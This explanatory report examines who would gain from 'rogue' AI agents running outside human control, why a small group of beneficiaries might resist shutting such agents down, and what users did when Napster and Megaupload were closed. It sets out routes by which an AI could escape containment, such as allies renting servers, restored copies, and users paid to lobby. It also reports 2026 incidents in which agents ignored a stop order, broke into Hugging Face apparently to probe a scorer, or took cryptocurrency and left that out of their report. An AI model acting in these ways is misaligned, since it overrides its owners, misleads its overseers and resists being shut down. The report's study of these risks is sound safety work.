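# Human beneficiaries of rogue AI services and the political cost of containment

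## What is a rogue AI service, and who would gain from one?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It can send messages, write and run software, rent computers and make payments. Normally a person or a company runs the agent and can switch it off. A rogue AI agent acts and keeps itself running outside the control of any person or organisation. Such an agent could pay people for work, sell services below the usual price or run software that others come to rely on, though discussions of rogue agents often focus on theft, hacking and weapons. If officials ordered its removal, these people would lose that income, those cheaper services or that software, and the officials might face their opposition.

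Suppose a small firm sets up an agent to translate labels and manuals for shops. The firm goes bankrupt and nobody takes over its accounts, but the agent keeps accepting orders, collecting fees and renting servers with the money.

| Term | Meaning | In the translation case |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI agent | An AI system that acts and keeps itself running outside the control of any person or organisation | The translating agent after the bankruptcy |
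| Rogue AI service | Anything of value that a rogue AI agent supplies to people: wages, goods, software, advice or company | Labels translated at a tenth of the usual price |
| Containment | Measures that stop a rogue AI agent from acting or spreading | The hosting company suspends the agent's server account |
| Eradication | Containment carried through until no working copy remains | Investigators also find and wipe a backup on a rented machine abroad |
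| Beneficiary | A person who gains from a rogue AI service, whether or not they know what supplies it | A shopkeeper who believes she is dealing with a translation bureau |
| Constituency | Beneficiaries who act together, or for whom others act, so that officials must take their interest into account | A retailers' association asks a minister to postpone the shutdown |
| Political cost | What officials lose by acting: votes, allies, court cases, public cooperation and time | The minister loses the association's support before an election |
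| Displacement | The move of users from a closed service to a substitute | The shopkeepers go to another cheap translator |
| Restoration | Human help that brings a removed AI system back, such as hosting, money, accounts or copies | A customer who saved a copy starts it on his own server |

A hosting company can help contain a rogue AI service on its own by suspending an account, but eradicating the service requires the cooperation of anyone who might hold a working copy, and some of those people may benefit from it.

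The press uses "rogue" more loosely. David Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, applied the word to three incidents from early 2026: an agent that published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, an agent that deleted its owner's emails in bulk while she told it to stop, and a Chinese agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Such disobedience can be alarming, but an agent whose owner can still shut it down is not rogue in the sense used here. Techdirt (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objected to the word altogether, as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the real issues. The definition in the table avoids most of this problem because it depends only on control. Under that definition, a rogue agent need not be malicious and may be a prompt and honest supplier.

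### Five kinds of beneficiary

The first people with something to lose from a shutdown are those the agent pays. They would lose their income and might not be paid for work they had finished. Sites such as RentAHuman already let AI agents hire people for errands. A remote worker who receives instructions by email and money by bank transfer has little reason to ask who the employer is. Even a worker who knows that the employer is an AI may assume that a company is responsible for it, and could easily be wrong.

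If the agent is shut down, customers who bought from it because it was cheaper lose the difference between its price and the next best offer. For a translated label, that difference is small. Customers who could not otherwise afford legal or medical advice may lose the service entirely. Most customers would probably not know they were buying from a rogue AI unless the seller advertised it.

A business that has built on a rogue agent's tools could lose more in a shutdown than a customer who only gets a discount. If a payroll company runs on software that the agent maintains, a shutdown would break its products, force a hurried rebuild and anger its clients. The company can inspect its contracts and invoices, so it is more likely than an ordinary customer to discover that its supplier has no owner. Its clients are less able to find this out, but the shutdown would affect them too.

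People who have grown attached to an AI companion lose the companion itself if it is shut down. A cheaper or better model may not replace it for them, as users showed when they protested OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. People attached to a companion generally know that they are talking to an AI, but they may never ask whether anyone controls it.

The last group has a financial stake in the agent's survival: whoever launched it and collects its earnings, investors, the companies that rent it servers, and anyone who holds property on its behalf. If it is shut down, they lose future income and perhaps capital, and exposure could lead to prosecution. They are the most likely to know exactly what the agent is. Some also own the machines it runs on, so they can obstruct containment in ways that customers can't.

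One person can belong to several of these groups. The larger groups would probably know less about the service. Its few financiers would be well informed, but it could have many customers who mostly didn't know they were using a rogue AI. Many of them would find out only when its shutdown was announced.

### Where the idea comes from

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes how human allies could protect rogue AIs from shutdown. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that many AI systems with roughly human abilities work together against humanity. People could find their servers and unplug them, so the AIs need premises and computers that are safe from shutdown. They win allies partly through threats and deception, and partly by handing over valuable intellectual property and instructions for making money, and by promising better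 treatment later. The allies then rent servers and acquire buildings in their own names. Because these headquarters would officially belong to humans, Karnofsky argues, the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond. Some people might help unwittingly, for example by manufacturing robots that contain hidden back doors.

He also supposes that such a headquarters could gather enough destructive potential and enough human allies to make people hesitate to attack it, much as they hesitate to attack many small countries. This comes close to the idea of political cost, but Karnofsky does not separate the effect of the weapons from the effect of the allies. Other countries may leave a country alone because of its missiles without caring about its citizens. His argument also does not depend on the AI being popular. In one version, a single AI needs only "a few human allies",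 whose activity might look from outside like a group of people renting servers for a trading business.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) discuss payment more directly in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They suggest that while robots were still not good enough to replace human labour, a self-preserving AI could covertly influence leaders and public opinion, hack infrastructure and get work done by "paying individuals or companies to complete tasks". It would therefore need to pay people only until robots could replace them. Bengio and colleagues accept that people and a useful but weaker AI might make a deal that benefits both, but they expect it to last only until the AI is able to take over. If they are right, beneficiaries would be defending an income that would end at a time they could not foresee. They also mention human empathy and the readiness to see consciousness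 in machines, but as reasons why somebody might deliberately build an AI with a drive to preserve itself. They do not discuss whether the same feelings would lead people to protect such an AI from removal.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a national economy that hands over one decision after another to automated systems until switching them off would cut people off from their livelihoods. A business that benefits from a rogue AI service would face the same problem on a smaller scale, though in the paper's scenario no agent has to escape. The paper also discusses what it calls unleashed agents, but the methods it lists for them are cryptocurrency theft, blackmail, copying across data centres and hijacking robots, none of which involves customers. A rogue AI service would combine the two cases, since it would be an uncontrolled agent with users who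 depend on it.

The fullest attempt to describe rogue AI services and who would gain from them is a fictional scenario with numerical estimates. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) branches off from *AI 2027*, an earlier and widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and imagines that self-copying agents begin to spread in mid-2026. In the scenario, about 100,000 rogue agents are operating by November 2026, and 70% of them are devoted to earning money. Most of these pay part of their earnings into anonymous accounts belonging to the people and companies who launched them. Ånestrand still counts them as rogue because they operate beyond anyone's control, even where they follow instructions. Clients can also hire rogue agents as freelancers through an underground marketplace called the Black Box, and these clients, at least, know what they are hiring.

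Human supporters appear early in 2027. By then the agents number about a million, and many have formed mutually beneficial relationships with people. A movement for AI rights draws in several hundred thousand rogue agents and "a few million human activists", and polls show that 20% of people favour legal rights for AI. Some anti-AI protests draw more than 50,000 people, and the two movements are mostly hostile to each other. Many governments make it a crime to pay or assist a rogue agent, though a few countries welcome the extra labour. Cloud companies, which profit from selling computing power to the agents, fight a rule that would require thorough checks of their customers' identities.

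Ånestrand invented all these figures, and supporting AI rights in general is different from defending a particular service. He also gives the supporters no credit in his summary of how the story ends. New secure hardware is meant to cut rogue agents off from computing power, and the most capable of them obtains a settlement because both sides fear mutual destruction. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum where the scenario was also posted, thought Ånestrand had missed that rogue agents would put much of their early effort into "building powerbases of humans". Ånestrand replied that some might, that the rights movement was a little like that, and that the idea would be interesting to explore further.

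### The position in late 2026

The agents in the real incidents of 2026 were not serving a public that stood to gain from them. In July, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the intrusion in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

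Tom's Guide, in *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, counts that intrusion among the first of its kind and describes another case, from 26 June. An OpenAI research model had to update a cryptocurrency trading app and could not get the free coins it needed on a test network. It wrote a script that derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases, obtained 362 wallet addresses, spent coins from one of them and did not say in its final report where the coins came from. OpenAI discovered this on 25 September. The coins had little real-world value, as Camila Grigera Naón (2026) points out in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet*. A rogue employer would need to be able to spend money without permission, but in this case the coins went on network fees and nobody earned a wage from them.

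Other cases from the year have the same gap. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists Claude and Gemini models that got into the systems of real organisations, an OpenAI agent that accessed an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and an Anthropic model that sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Many of the breaches on the list happened during evaluation and testing.

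The report that comes closest to describing rogue agents dealing with strangers is weak evidence. *Rogue AI's Day at the Zoo* (2026) relays a claim by researchers who call themselves "swarmchasers". It appeared in Fat Tail Daily, an investment newsletter that was promoting its own AI product at the time. The researchers say they hid an email address in invisible text on the web, along with a promise to answer questions. They received 33 emails from AI agents asking for help with questions about Alibaba's mapping service, and traced the senders to servers owned by Tencent. If the account is accurate, the agents asked people for favours and offered only thanks, and somebody could probably have switched them off, because they ran on a large company's servers.

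A news search covering 1 October 2026 onwards turned up no uncontrolled agent with customers either. One could still exist, since an agent that passed for an ordinary online business would be hard to spot. There is also a technical reason to expect few. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the leading AI companies could plausibly have started a small unauthorised deployment in early 2026, but could not have kept it going if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become much more plausible within months. A company can stop an agent on its own servers without having to persuade the public, so political cost matters in practice only once an agent can outlast that first response and has had time to find users.

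For now, evidence about beneficiaries has to come from services that people ran and that somebody closed or tried to close: file-sharing sites, darknet markets, fraudulent investment schemes, banned platforms and AI models withdrawn by their makers. In all of these cases, the number of people who complain is a poor guide to how hard the removal will be. In Ånestrand's scenario, for example, millions of activists do not stop governments from outlawing help to rogue agents. Meanwhile, a cloud provider, or one of its employees, notices that a customer is really a runaway copy of a frontier model, expects that reporting it would lead to confiscation without compensation, and quietly sells access to it instead. This makes the model harder to eradicate, though nobody involved has protested. Whether people would object to the removal of a rogue AI service is therefore a separate question from whether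 their objection would change the outcome.

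## Why might a minority of users outweigh a larger public at risk?

Suppose a rogue AI service has 2 million users in a country of 300 million people, and saves each user $30 a month, or $60 million in total. (These figures are invented.) The service also exposes the whole country to a danger, such as a payment system failure, with an expected harm of $200 million a month, or about 67 cents a person. Removing the service would leave the country $140 million a month better off. But each user would lose $30 a month, while each person protected would gain 67 cents, so a user has about 45 times as much at stake.

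The political scientist James Q. Wilson built a theory of regulation on this kind of imbalance, sorting policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he set it out most fully in a 1980 book of that name, after sending students to study how government agencies regulate in practice. Most of the examples below come from *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980), which compares Wilson's scheme with an older one.

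| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over unfair labour practices | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody has to take up the cause of the many, as with car safety laws |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: a few people obtain a favour that the rest hardly notice, such as a subsidy for one product | Majoritarian politics: most people pay and most benefit, as with social security |

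Removing the AI service would be entrepreneurial politics, because 2 million users would lose out and 300 million people would benefit. A law exempting the service from removal would be client politics, because the users would benefit and the larger public would bear the risk. Similarly, *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on interest groups, treats tax loopholes as client politics, while Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001) lists closing them as entrepreneurial politics. Users might therefore do better to seek a quiet exemption than to fight removal in public.

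Wilson thought that the few can lose. In the 1960s the US Congress passed car safety laws over the objections of well-organised businesses. Gustavsson explains that legislators in such conflicts can gain a good deal by attacking an identifiable evil, and have little reason to compromise. An AI that nobody controls would be easy to attack in this way.

### Does losing $30 hurt more than gaining it?

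People tend to dislike losing a sum more than they like gaining the same sum. Economists call this loss aversion and measure it with a coefficient. At a coefficient of 2, losing $30 hurts as much as gaining $60 pleases. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. A stricter choice of studies can bring the figure much closer to 1, where losses and gains count equally.

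At a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.955, a user's $30 loss weighs about as much as a $59 gain. If the public regards its protection as a gain, the ratio between the two stakes rises from 45 to about 88. Removal would still be worthwhile, because even if officials gave full weight to the users' loss aversion and none to anybody else's, they would count the users' loss as $117 million a month against $200 million of harm.

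Much depends on the baseline from which people measure gains and losses. Gustavsson raised a similar difficulty with Wilson's scheme, in which costs and benefits look different depending on whether they are measured from the present arrangement or from a world without any policy. Users who have had the service for two years will probably feel its removal as a loss, whereas in the first week they might have seen it as the end of a windfall. People who felt safe before the service appeared may also regard the new danger as a loss. In that case, loss aversion applies to both sides and the ratio stays at 45.

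### Why $30 a month is rarely enough

Having more at stake than others does not by itself make a person act. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) explained why self-interested people often fail to pursue an aim they all share. If a campaign saves the AI service, every user keeps the $30 a month, including those who did nothing. A year of the service is worth $360 to a user, but if her letter to her representative raised the chance of a reprieve by one in a million, the letter would be worth less than a twentieth of a cent to her. Each user would therefore do better to let others write.

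A person will pay for a whole campaign alone only if her share of the group's gain is larger than the cost of the campaign. Here, 2 million users share a gain of $60 million a month equally, so each gains $30 a month, and no user would pay for a $1 million campaign alone.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to pay the full cost alone. He called it "intermediate" if no member would do so but the group is small enough for members to notice who isn't contributing. Such a group may or may not manage to cooperate. In a "latent" group, such as the 2 million users, nobody notices if one member doesn't contribute, and he expected no action without some separate reward or penalty. Larger groups also cost more to organise. One of his examples is shareholders in big corporations, who have the legal power to dismiss bad managers but typically own too little to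 make the effort worthwhile.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to 300 million people who would gain 67 cents each. On Olson's assumptions neither side would organise, and the 45-to-1 ratio would compare two negligible incentives. So it helps to ask directly which side is organised. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* replaces Wilson's distinction with one between organised and unorganised groups, on the ground that politics partly determines who bears a policy's costs. It defines an organised group as one that understands its interests, has a practical programme, can act together, and can reward or punish politicians. The National Rifle Association meets all four criteria. About 80% of both Democrats and Republicans favoured stronger background checks at gun shows, but Congress rejected them several times.

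### What could organise the users

A campaign to keep the service is easier to fund if a few beneficiaries are large. Suppose that the 2 million users save $24 a month each, and that the remaining $12 million goes to ten companies that have built products on the AI's software. Each company saves $1.2 million a month, or $14.4 million a year. Any one of them would have reason to fund a $1 million campaign alone if it raised the chance of keeping the service for another year by about seven percentage points or more. The total benefit is still $60 million a month, but the group is now privileged in Olson's sense, because one member would fund the campaign even if ordinary users, who would also benefit, contributed nothing.

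Companies already do much of the lobbying in the United States. Olson counted 825 business organisations among the 1,247 groups in an index of registered lobbies. According to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, corporations and trade or professional associations made up about 52% of the organised interests in a 2006 directory of Washington representatives.

Users could also lobby through an organisation that exists for another purpose. Olson argued that large lobbies are usually by-products of organisations that do something else. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for help with malpractice suits and for its journal, which 89% of doctors in a Michigan survey received, and their membership supported its political work. In the translation example, the retailers' association would already have staff, members' addresses and a minister's telephone number. Shopkeepers already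 pay their subscriptions for other reasons, so the association would not need to persuade each one that hers could save the translator. An AI service with money could even provide its own incentive, such as a free month for every user who wrote to a legislator.

A service with direct access to its users can also make protest almost effortless. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) describes how Uber added a tab to its app that let passengers object to proposed regulation by pressing a button. Uber chose the timing and the message, and each passenger spent a few seconds. TikTok later prompted its users similarly. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California* reports that Google used its own services in Australia to lobby people against a law that would make it pay for news. When protesting takes ten seconds instead of an hour, a small stake or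 mere annoyance may be enough to make users do it.

Culpepper and Thelen also argue that a platform may benefit from its users before any of them protests. Politicians expect trouble if they interfere with something that people use every day, so they leave it alone. This "platform power" partly escapes Olson's objection, since it works through what politicians fear. But it depends on conditions that a rogue AI service might not meet:

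- The platform needs scale and a place in people's daily routines. A cheap translator that a shop uses twice a year has neither.
- Its users must be able to vote where the decision is made. Airbnb struggled in New York because many of its customers lived elsewhere. If the AI's 2 million users were spread evenly over 40 countries, each government would face only 50,000 of them.
- The users must think of themselves as consumers. In Denmark, unions turned the argument over Uber into one about tax evasion and the welfare state. Their videos drew over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost the argument.
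- The decision must lie with somebody who worries about public opinion. India's telecoms regulator ruled against Facebook's free, restricted internet service in 2016, despite a $45 million publicity campaign, and complained of an "orchestrated opinion poll".

A rogue AI service would find the third condition especially hard to meet. Many customers would first learn that their supplier was an AI outside anybody's control when it asked them to defend it. Some would do so anyway. Others would start to think about the danger or their own legal position, so by asking for help the service could lose customers it would otherwise have kept.

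### Leaving or complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation in decline, which he called exit, and staying to complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so more likely to complain. Hirschman wasn't writing about services that a government closes, but the distinction still applies to them if exit means moving to a substitute and voice means objecting to officials.

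In the example, a legal competitor might cut its price until the AI was only $5 a month cheaper. Each user's stake would then fall to 7.5 times that of a person protected, and the users' total loss would fall to $10 million a month. Users would have less reason to write a letter, even though nobody had changed their mind about the danger.

Hirschman also noticed that the customers who care most about quality may leave first, which deprives the others of their best advocates. With a rogue AI service, the users who can afford a more expensive substitute may also be the ones who know how to reach a journalist or a minister. The remaining users could have more reason to complain, because they have no alternative, but fewer ways to be heard. A small number of protesters would therefore be weak evidence that closing the service did little harm.

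### Who speaks for harm that never happens?

The expected harm of $200 million a month could come from a steady stream of small losses, or from a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of a disaster that costs $200 billion. In the second case, the service would have nearly a nine-in-ten chance of running for ten years without a disaster, and its defenders could point to a clean record. If officials removed it, they could not prove that they had prevented a disaster. Users would start losing the service's benefits immediately, and each could calculate how much she had lost.

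The people who would be saved by removing a rogue AI service do not know that it would save them. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes this point about "future victims of gun violence", who cannot organise because nobody can yet identify them. Politicians may still act for an unorganised public if they expect it to become angry later and hold them responsible. But a politician who let a rogue AI service continue could hope that any disaster would come after the next election, or that nobody would trace it to that decision.

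Some organisations would still have reason to speak for the public. An insurer liable for a tenth of the damage from a disaster would carry an expected cost of $20 million a month, far more than any of the ten companies in the example would save. If it recognised the risk, it could pay for a campaign for removal, and the conflict would move towards Wilson's interest group politics. The example may therefore understate the public's influence by spreading the harm evenly over 300 million people.

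A visible disaster could also produce a spokesman. If the $200 billion loss fell on 100,000 households at $2 million each, every household would know it was a victim and would have far more at stake than any user. Gustavsson reports that Wilson expected important new policies to follow dramatic events, unusual leadership or a gradual change in public opinion. Prospect's review of *Billionaire Backlash*, by Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, describes how corporate scandals turn vague public discontent into outrage and make it embarrassing for legislators to block reform.

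This reply to the pessimistic argument has some force, but it is unreliable. *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, the Niskanen Center's interview with the two authors, describes public concern as having a mixed record of changing policy, especially in the United States. Culpepper and Thelen found that Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about surveillance helped to strengthen a European privacy law that was already in draft, but added that angry consumers have short memories. If the AI service itself caused a disaster, the public reaction would also come too late for the victims. A smaller scandal involving a similar agent might rouse the public with less harm, if people saw the connection.

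### Predictions for the five kinds of beneficiary

If these theories are right, the amount of protest a closure provokes should depend less on the number of users than on whether they have a substitute, whether somebody can organise them, and whether they can complain without incriminating themselves. The table gives the resulting prediction for each kind of beneficiary and the evidence that would count against it.

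| Beneficiary | Expected response | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whom the agent pays | Most leave quietly for other work; those who are owed large sums protest | Scattered workers campaign to keep the agent running after it has paid them in full |
| Customers who buy because it is cheap | Leave quietly for the next cheapest supplier | Customers with a close substitute organise without any prompt or outside organiser |
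| Businesses built on its tools | Protest through lawyers and trade associations, mostly for more time | Businesses with large stakes accept immediate closure in silence |
| People attached to an AI companion | Protest publicly, even in small numbers | Most accept a cheaper or better model without complaint |
| People with a financial stake in its survival | Hide, and move money or copies out of reach | They defend the agent openly in their own names despite the risk of prosecution |

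Workers could behave differently if they lived close together. A thousand people who collect parcels for the agent in one town know one another and share a mayor, whereas remote workers in different countries may never learn that they had the same employer. Unpaid wages would also give each worker a private claim to pursue, and the free-rider problem Olson described doesn't arise when only the claimant benefits. But a worker can demand her pay without wanting the agent to survive. If paying or assisting a rogue agent became a crime, as it does in many countries in Ånestrand's scenario, even workers with a good claim might keep quiet.

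Businesses would probably be the most effective at delaying a closure, because they are few, have a lot to lose, and can often share the cost of a lawyer. Most would care more about keeping their own products working than about keeping the AI, so a transition period might satisfy them. A business that knew its supplier was a rogue AI and had hidden this from its clients would have a reason to stay out of the argument.

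Companion users are the hardest group to fit into Olson's theory. He wrote mainly about economic interests and said the theory was not particularly useful for groups held together by personal affection. Someone who expects to lose a companion may protest because staying silent feels like abandoning it, regardless of how much difference one letter makes.

Financiers come closest to Olson's privileged group, because a single financier may gain enough to pay for the agent's whole defence. They also have the most to fear from exposure, so they might fund a users' campaign through somebody else, or avoid politics and pay for a server in another country. A company that rents servers to thousands of lawful customers can more safely lobby in the open, opposing identity checks for all its customers without mentioning the rogue agent.

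## What did users do when Napster, Megaupload and The Pirate Bay were attacked?

File-sharing services let people copy music, films and other files for free, usually without the copyright owner's permission. Napster, Megaupload and The Pirate Bay each had tens of millions of users at their height, and courts or police moved against all three. Their users were in much the same position as shopkeepers who order from a rogue translator because it is cheap. They stood to lose a bargain, but they could easily find other suppliers. If the predictions in the previous section are right, most of them should have left without protest.

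An attack on a popular service can lead to backlash, in which users protest or retaliate, or to rescue, in which somebody gets the service running again. It can also change the law or the strength of political parties for years afterwards. Any of these can happen without the others.

### Napster (1999 to 2001)

Shawn Fanning, a university student in Boston, released Napster in June 1999. The program let people search one another's music collections and copy songs directly between their computers, but every search went through an index on the company's servers. Napster claimed about 20 million registered users by the summer of 2000. Media Metrix, a firm that measured internet audiences, counted 26.4 million people using the program at its peak in February 2001.

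The big record companies sued Napster in December 1999, and the rock band Metallica sued in April 2000. In May Metallica's drummer, Lars Ulrich, delivered a list of about 335,000 user names to Napster's office and demanded that the company block them. Napster blocked more than 300,000 accounts. In July Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered the company to stop users copying the record companies' songs, but an appeals court suspended her order two days later. The appeals court upheld most of her reasoning in February 2001, and from March Napster had to filter out songs the record companies identified.

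Most users who resisted did so in small, practical ways. About 30,000 of the people on Metallica's list declared that the band had misidentified them, and Napster let them back in when the band did not take them to court. Others opened new accounts. When Napster introduced the filter, users misspelled artists' names or wrote them in pig Latin to get past it.

Napster itself organized much of the political activity. In July 2000 it asked users to buy CDs by musicians who supported it, and in April 2001 it invited users to Washington for a teach-in and a concert around the time of a Senate hearing. Napster's audience kept growing between the first court order and the appeal ruling. Some people probably learned about the service from news of the case, and others may have hurried to download what they could, but the program was spreading fast anyway.

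A few politicians sympathised. Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, held hearings on online music and pressed the record companies to license their songs. But Congress passed no law to keep Napster open, and the decision lay with federal judges, whom users could not vote out. Napster stopped file-sharing in July 2001 while it worked on its filter. Patel then told it to stay offline until the filter caught every infringing song, and the free service never came back.

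By the time Napster stopped in July 2001, many users had already gone elsewhere. The research firm Webnoize estimated that people copied 2.79 billion files through Napster that February, and 3.05 billion in August through four rivals, FastTrack (the network behind Kazaa), Audiogalaxy, iMesh and Gnutella. On these figures, users had fully replaced Napster within six months.

Volunteers had also worked out how Napster's servers communicated and ran their own, and a small program called Napigator let users connect Napster's software to them. These servers never became as popular as Kazaa. After the courts shut Napster down, some of its users moved to Gnutella, which had no central index and so could not be closed by suing one company.

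### Megaupload (2012)

Megaupload stored files on its own servers. A user could upload a film and publish a link for anyone to follow, while a sister site, Megavideo, streamed films directly. *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) reports the company's claim of more than 180 million registered users. US prosecutors counted 66.6 million and alleged that 90% of them had never stored anything on the site, a figure that Danaher and Smith (2014) quote in *Gone in 60 Seconds*. If the prosecutors were right, fewer than 7 million registered users had files of their own to lose.

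On 19 January 2012 the US Justice Department announced criminal charges against Megaupload and seized its servers, and police carried out raids in eight countries. New Zealand police arrested the site's founder, Kim Dotcom, at his mansion near Auckland. By 22 January nobody could download anything from Megaupload, and visitors saw a government warning about piracy instead.

Wikipedia and thousands of other websites had blacked out their pages the day before the seizure to protest against the Stop Online Piracy Act, or SOPA. The bill would have let the US government obtain court orders requiring search engines, payment companies and others to cut off foreign sites accused of piracy. Google collected about 7 million signatures against it. On 20 January leaders in Congress shelved SOPA and a similar Senate bill.

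Megaupload's users probably deserve little credit for this decision, even though it followed the seizure. The White House had criticised the bills on 14 January, and several sponsors had withdrawn their support during the blackout, before the seizure. The companies and volunteers behind the campaign were mainly defending lawful websites. If anything, the seizure helped them afterwards, since they could argue that the government already had enough power to close a site like Megaupload.

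Within hours of the Megaupload seizure, Anonymous, a loose collective of hackers, retaliated by knocking offline the websites of the Justice Department, the FBI, Universal Music and the main US film and music trade bodies. It claimed that more than 5,600 people took part. Some of them may have done so unknowingly, because links on social media led to a page that made the visitor's browser join the attack. The websites soon came back, and the government kept Megaupload's servers.

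Kyle Goodwin, who filmed high-school sports in Ohio, had stored copies of his videos on Megaupload and lost the originals when a hard drive failed. In 2012, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, he asked a federal court in Virginia to return his files. They were stored among the data on about 1,100 servers owned by the hosting company Carpathia, which said keeping the machines cost it $9,000 a day. Five years later, Goodwin still did not have his videos. Meanwhile, a Dutch hosting company had wiped more than 600 other Megaupload servers.

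Goodwin was a sympathetic claimant who had broken no law, but he could go to court only after the seizure, so he could not delay it. He asked for his own property back, like a worker who wants her unpaid wages from a rogue AI, and did not ask for Megaupload to reopen.

#### Dotcom's party and the extradition

Dotcom tried to turn his case into a political cause. In 2014 he founded the Internet Party in New Zealand and gave it about NZ$3.5 million. He could not stand for election because he was not a citizen. The party formed an alliance with Mana, a small left-wing Māori party. The alliance won 34,094 votes (1.42%) and no seats. Dotcom blamed the result on his own reputation.

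Megaupload's users were also poorly placed to help Dotcom, because they were a small share of internet users in the two countries handling his case. Danaher and Smith estimate that Megaupload and Megavideo had 5.2 million visitors in Spain in December 2011, almost 17% of the country's internet users. The sites had about 72,000 visitors, or 2% of internet users, in New Zealand, whose government would decide whether to extradite him. They had 4.3 million, or less than 2%, in the United States, which brought the charges.

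Dotcom has had far more success in delaying his own extradition. *Courts of New Zealand's *Dotcom v Minister of Justice & Anor* (2026)* sets out the main steps:

- In 2020 New Zealand's Supreme Court found Dotcom and three colleagues eligible for extradition. The United States later withdrew its request for one of them, who was terminally ill.
- Two others pleaded guilty in New Zealand, and a court there sentenced them to prison in June 2023.
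- In August 2024 the justice minister decided to surrender Dotcom. He accepted that Dotcom would probably face at least 30 years in a US prison, against 12 to 15 years for similar offences in New Zealand.
- The High Court rejected Dotcom's challenge in 2025, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal on 1 July 2026.

Dotcom was on bail at the time of that ruling and could still seek to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to The Straits Times' *Megaupload founder Kim Dotcom loses latest appeal against extradition to US*. Courts of New Zealand's *Kim Dotcom v Minister of Justice and Commissioner of Police* (2026) shows that he has since asked that court for permission to appeal. The court had announced no decision by mid-August. George News' *Why the Case Against Kim Dotcom Should Be Reconsidered* (2026), an openly partisan article by a friend of his, notes that no American jury had heard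 the case by 12 October 2026.

The authorities closed Megaupload in four days but have spent more than 14 years trying to bring its founder, Kim Dotcom, to trial. The delay came from one wealthy defendant using the courts, and it did not bring Megaupload back. A rogue AI agent might have no owner to extradite, so removing it could be legally simpler than convicting Dotcom.

The case did embarrass New Zealand's government. George News recounts that the country's electronic spy agency had unlawfully intercepted Dotcom's communications, and that Prime Minister John Key apologised to him in September 2012. Parliament responded in August 2013 by voting 61 to 59 to widen the agency's powers to spy on New Zealanders.

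A later court ruling may help Dotcom, but Megaupload's users had no part in it. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for Cox, an internet provider that record companies had sued over its customers' piracy. The court held that a company is not liable merely for serving the public while knowing that some customers will infringe copyright. George News argues that this weakens the case against Dotcom, but concedes that Cox was a civil case and that prosecutors accuse Megaupload of doing more than Cox did.

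### Did people buy films or find another site?

Three studies measured what happened to films and their viewers after a shutdown. Danaher and Smith obtained weekly figures for digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries from three major studios. They could not simply compare sales before and after the Megaupload seizure, because sales also change with Christmas and new releases. Instead they asked whether sales rose more in countries where more people had used Megaupload. Their estimate works like this:

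sales after the shutdown = expected sales without it × e^(b × m)

Here *m* is the share of a country's internet users who visited Megaupload or Megavideo in December 2011, and *b* measures how strongly sales responded to the shutdown. The preferred estimates of *b* for sales run from about 2.5 to 3.2. At those values, sales would have been 52% to 73% higher than without the shutdown in Spain, where *m* was 0.169, and about 5% or 6% higher in the United States, where *m* was 0.018. But Spain had been buying only about 2,400 of these films a week, against 166,000 in the United States, so even a large percentage increase there would have added few sales.

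Across all 12 countries, Danaher and Smith estimate that the shutdown raised the three studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5% over the next 18 weeks. That was 53,500 to 66,400 extra sales and rentals a week, worth about $400,000 to $500,000 at the prices they assume. The two sites had about 24 million visitors in those countries in December, so the increase was roughly one purchase or rental a week for every 400 visitors. These estimates leave out DVDs, cinema tickets and films from other studios, but most former users clearly didn't buy or rent these films online instead.

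Danaher and Smith repeated the analysis a year later to test whether the pattern was seasonal, and found no similar rise. They could not tell whether the effect lasted beyond 18 weeks. Their results also reflect more than the loss of one site, because the shutdown frightened some of the obvious substitutes out of the market. Several competitors changed their policies after the arrests. Fileserve, for example, let people download only files they had uploaded themselves.

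Peukert and colleagues collected weekend cinema takings for 308 films in 14 countries in 2011 and 2012, and compared films that had been available through Megavideo with films that had not. After the shutdown, takings for the average Megavideo film fell by about two thirds relative to the others. The estimate is very imprecise, partly because only 5.5% of the observations come from after the shutdown.

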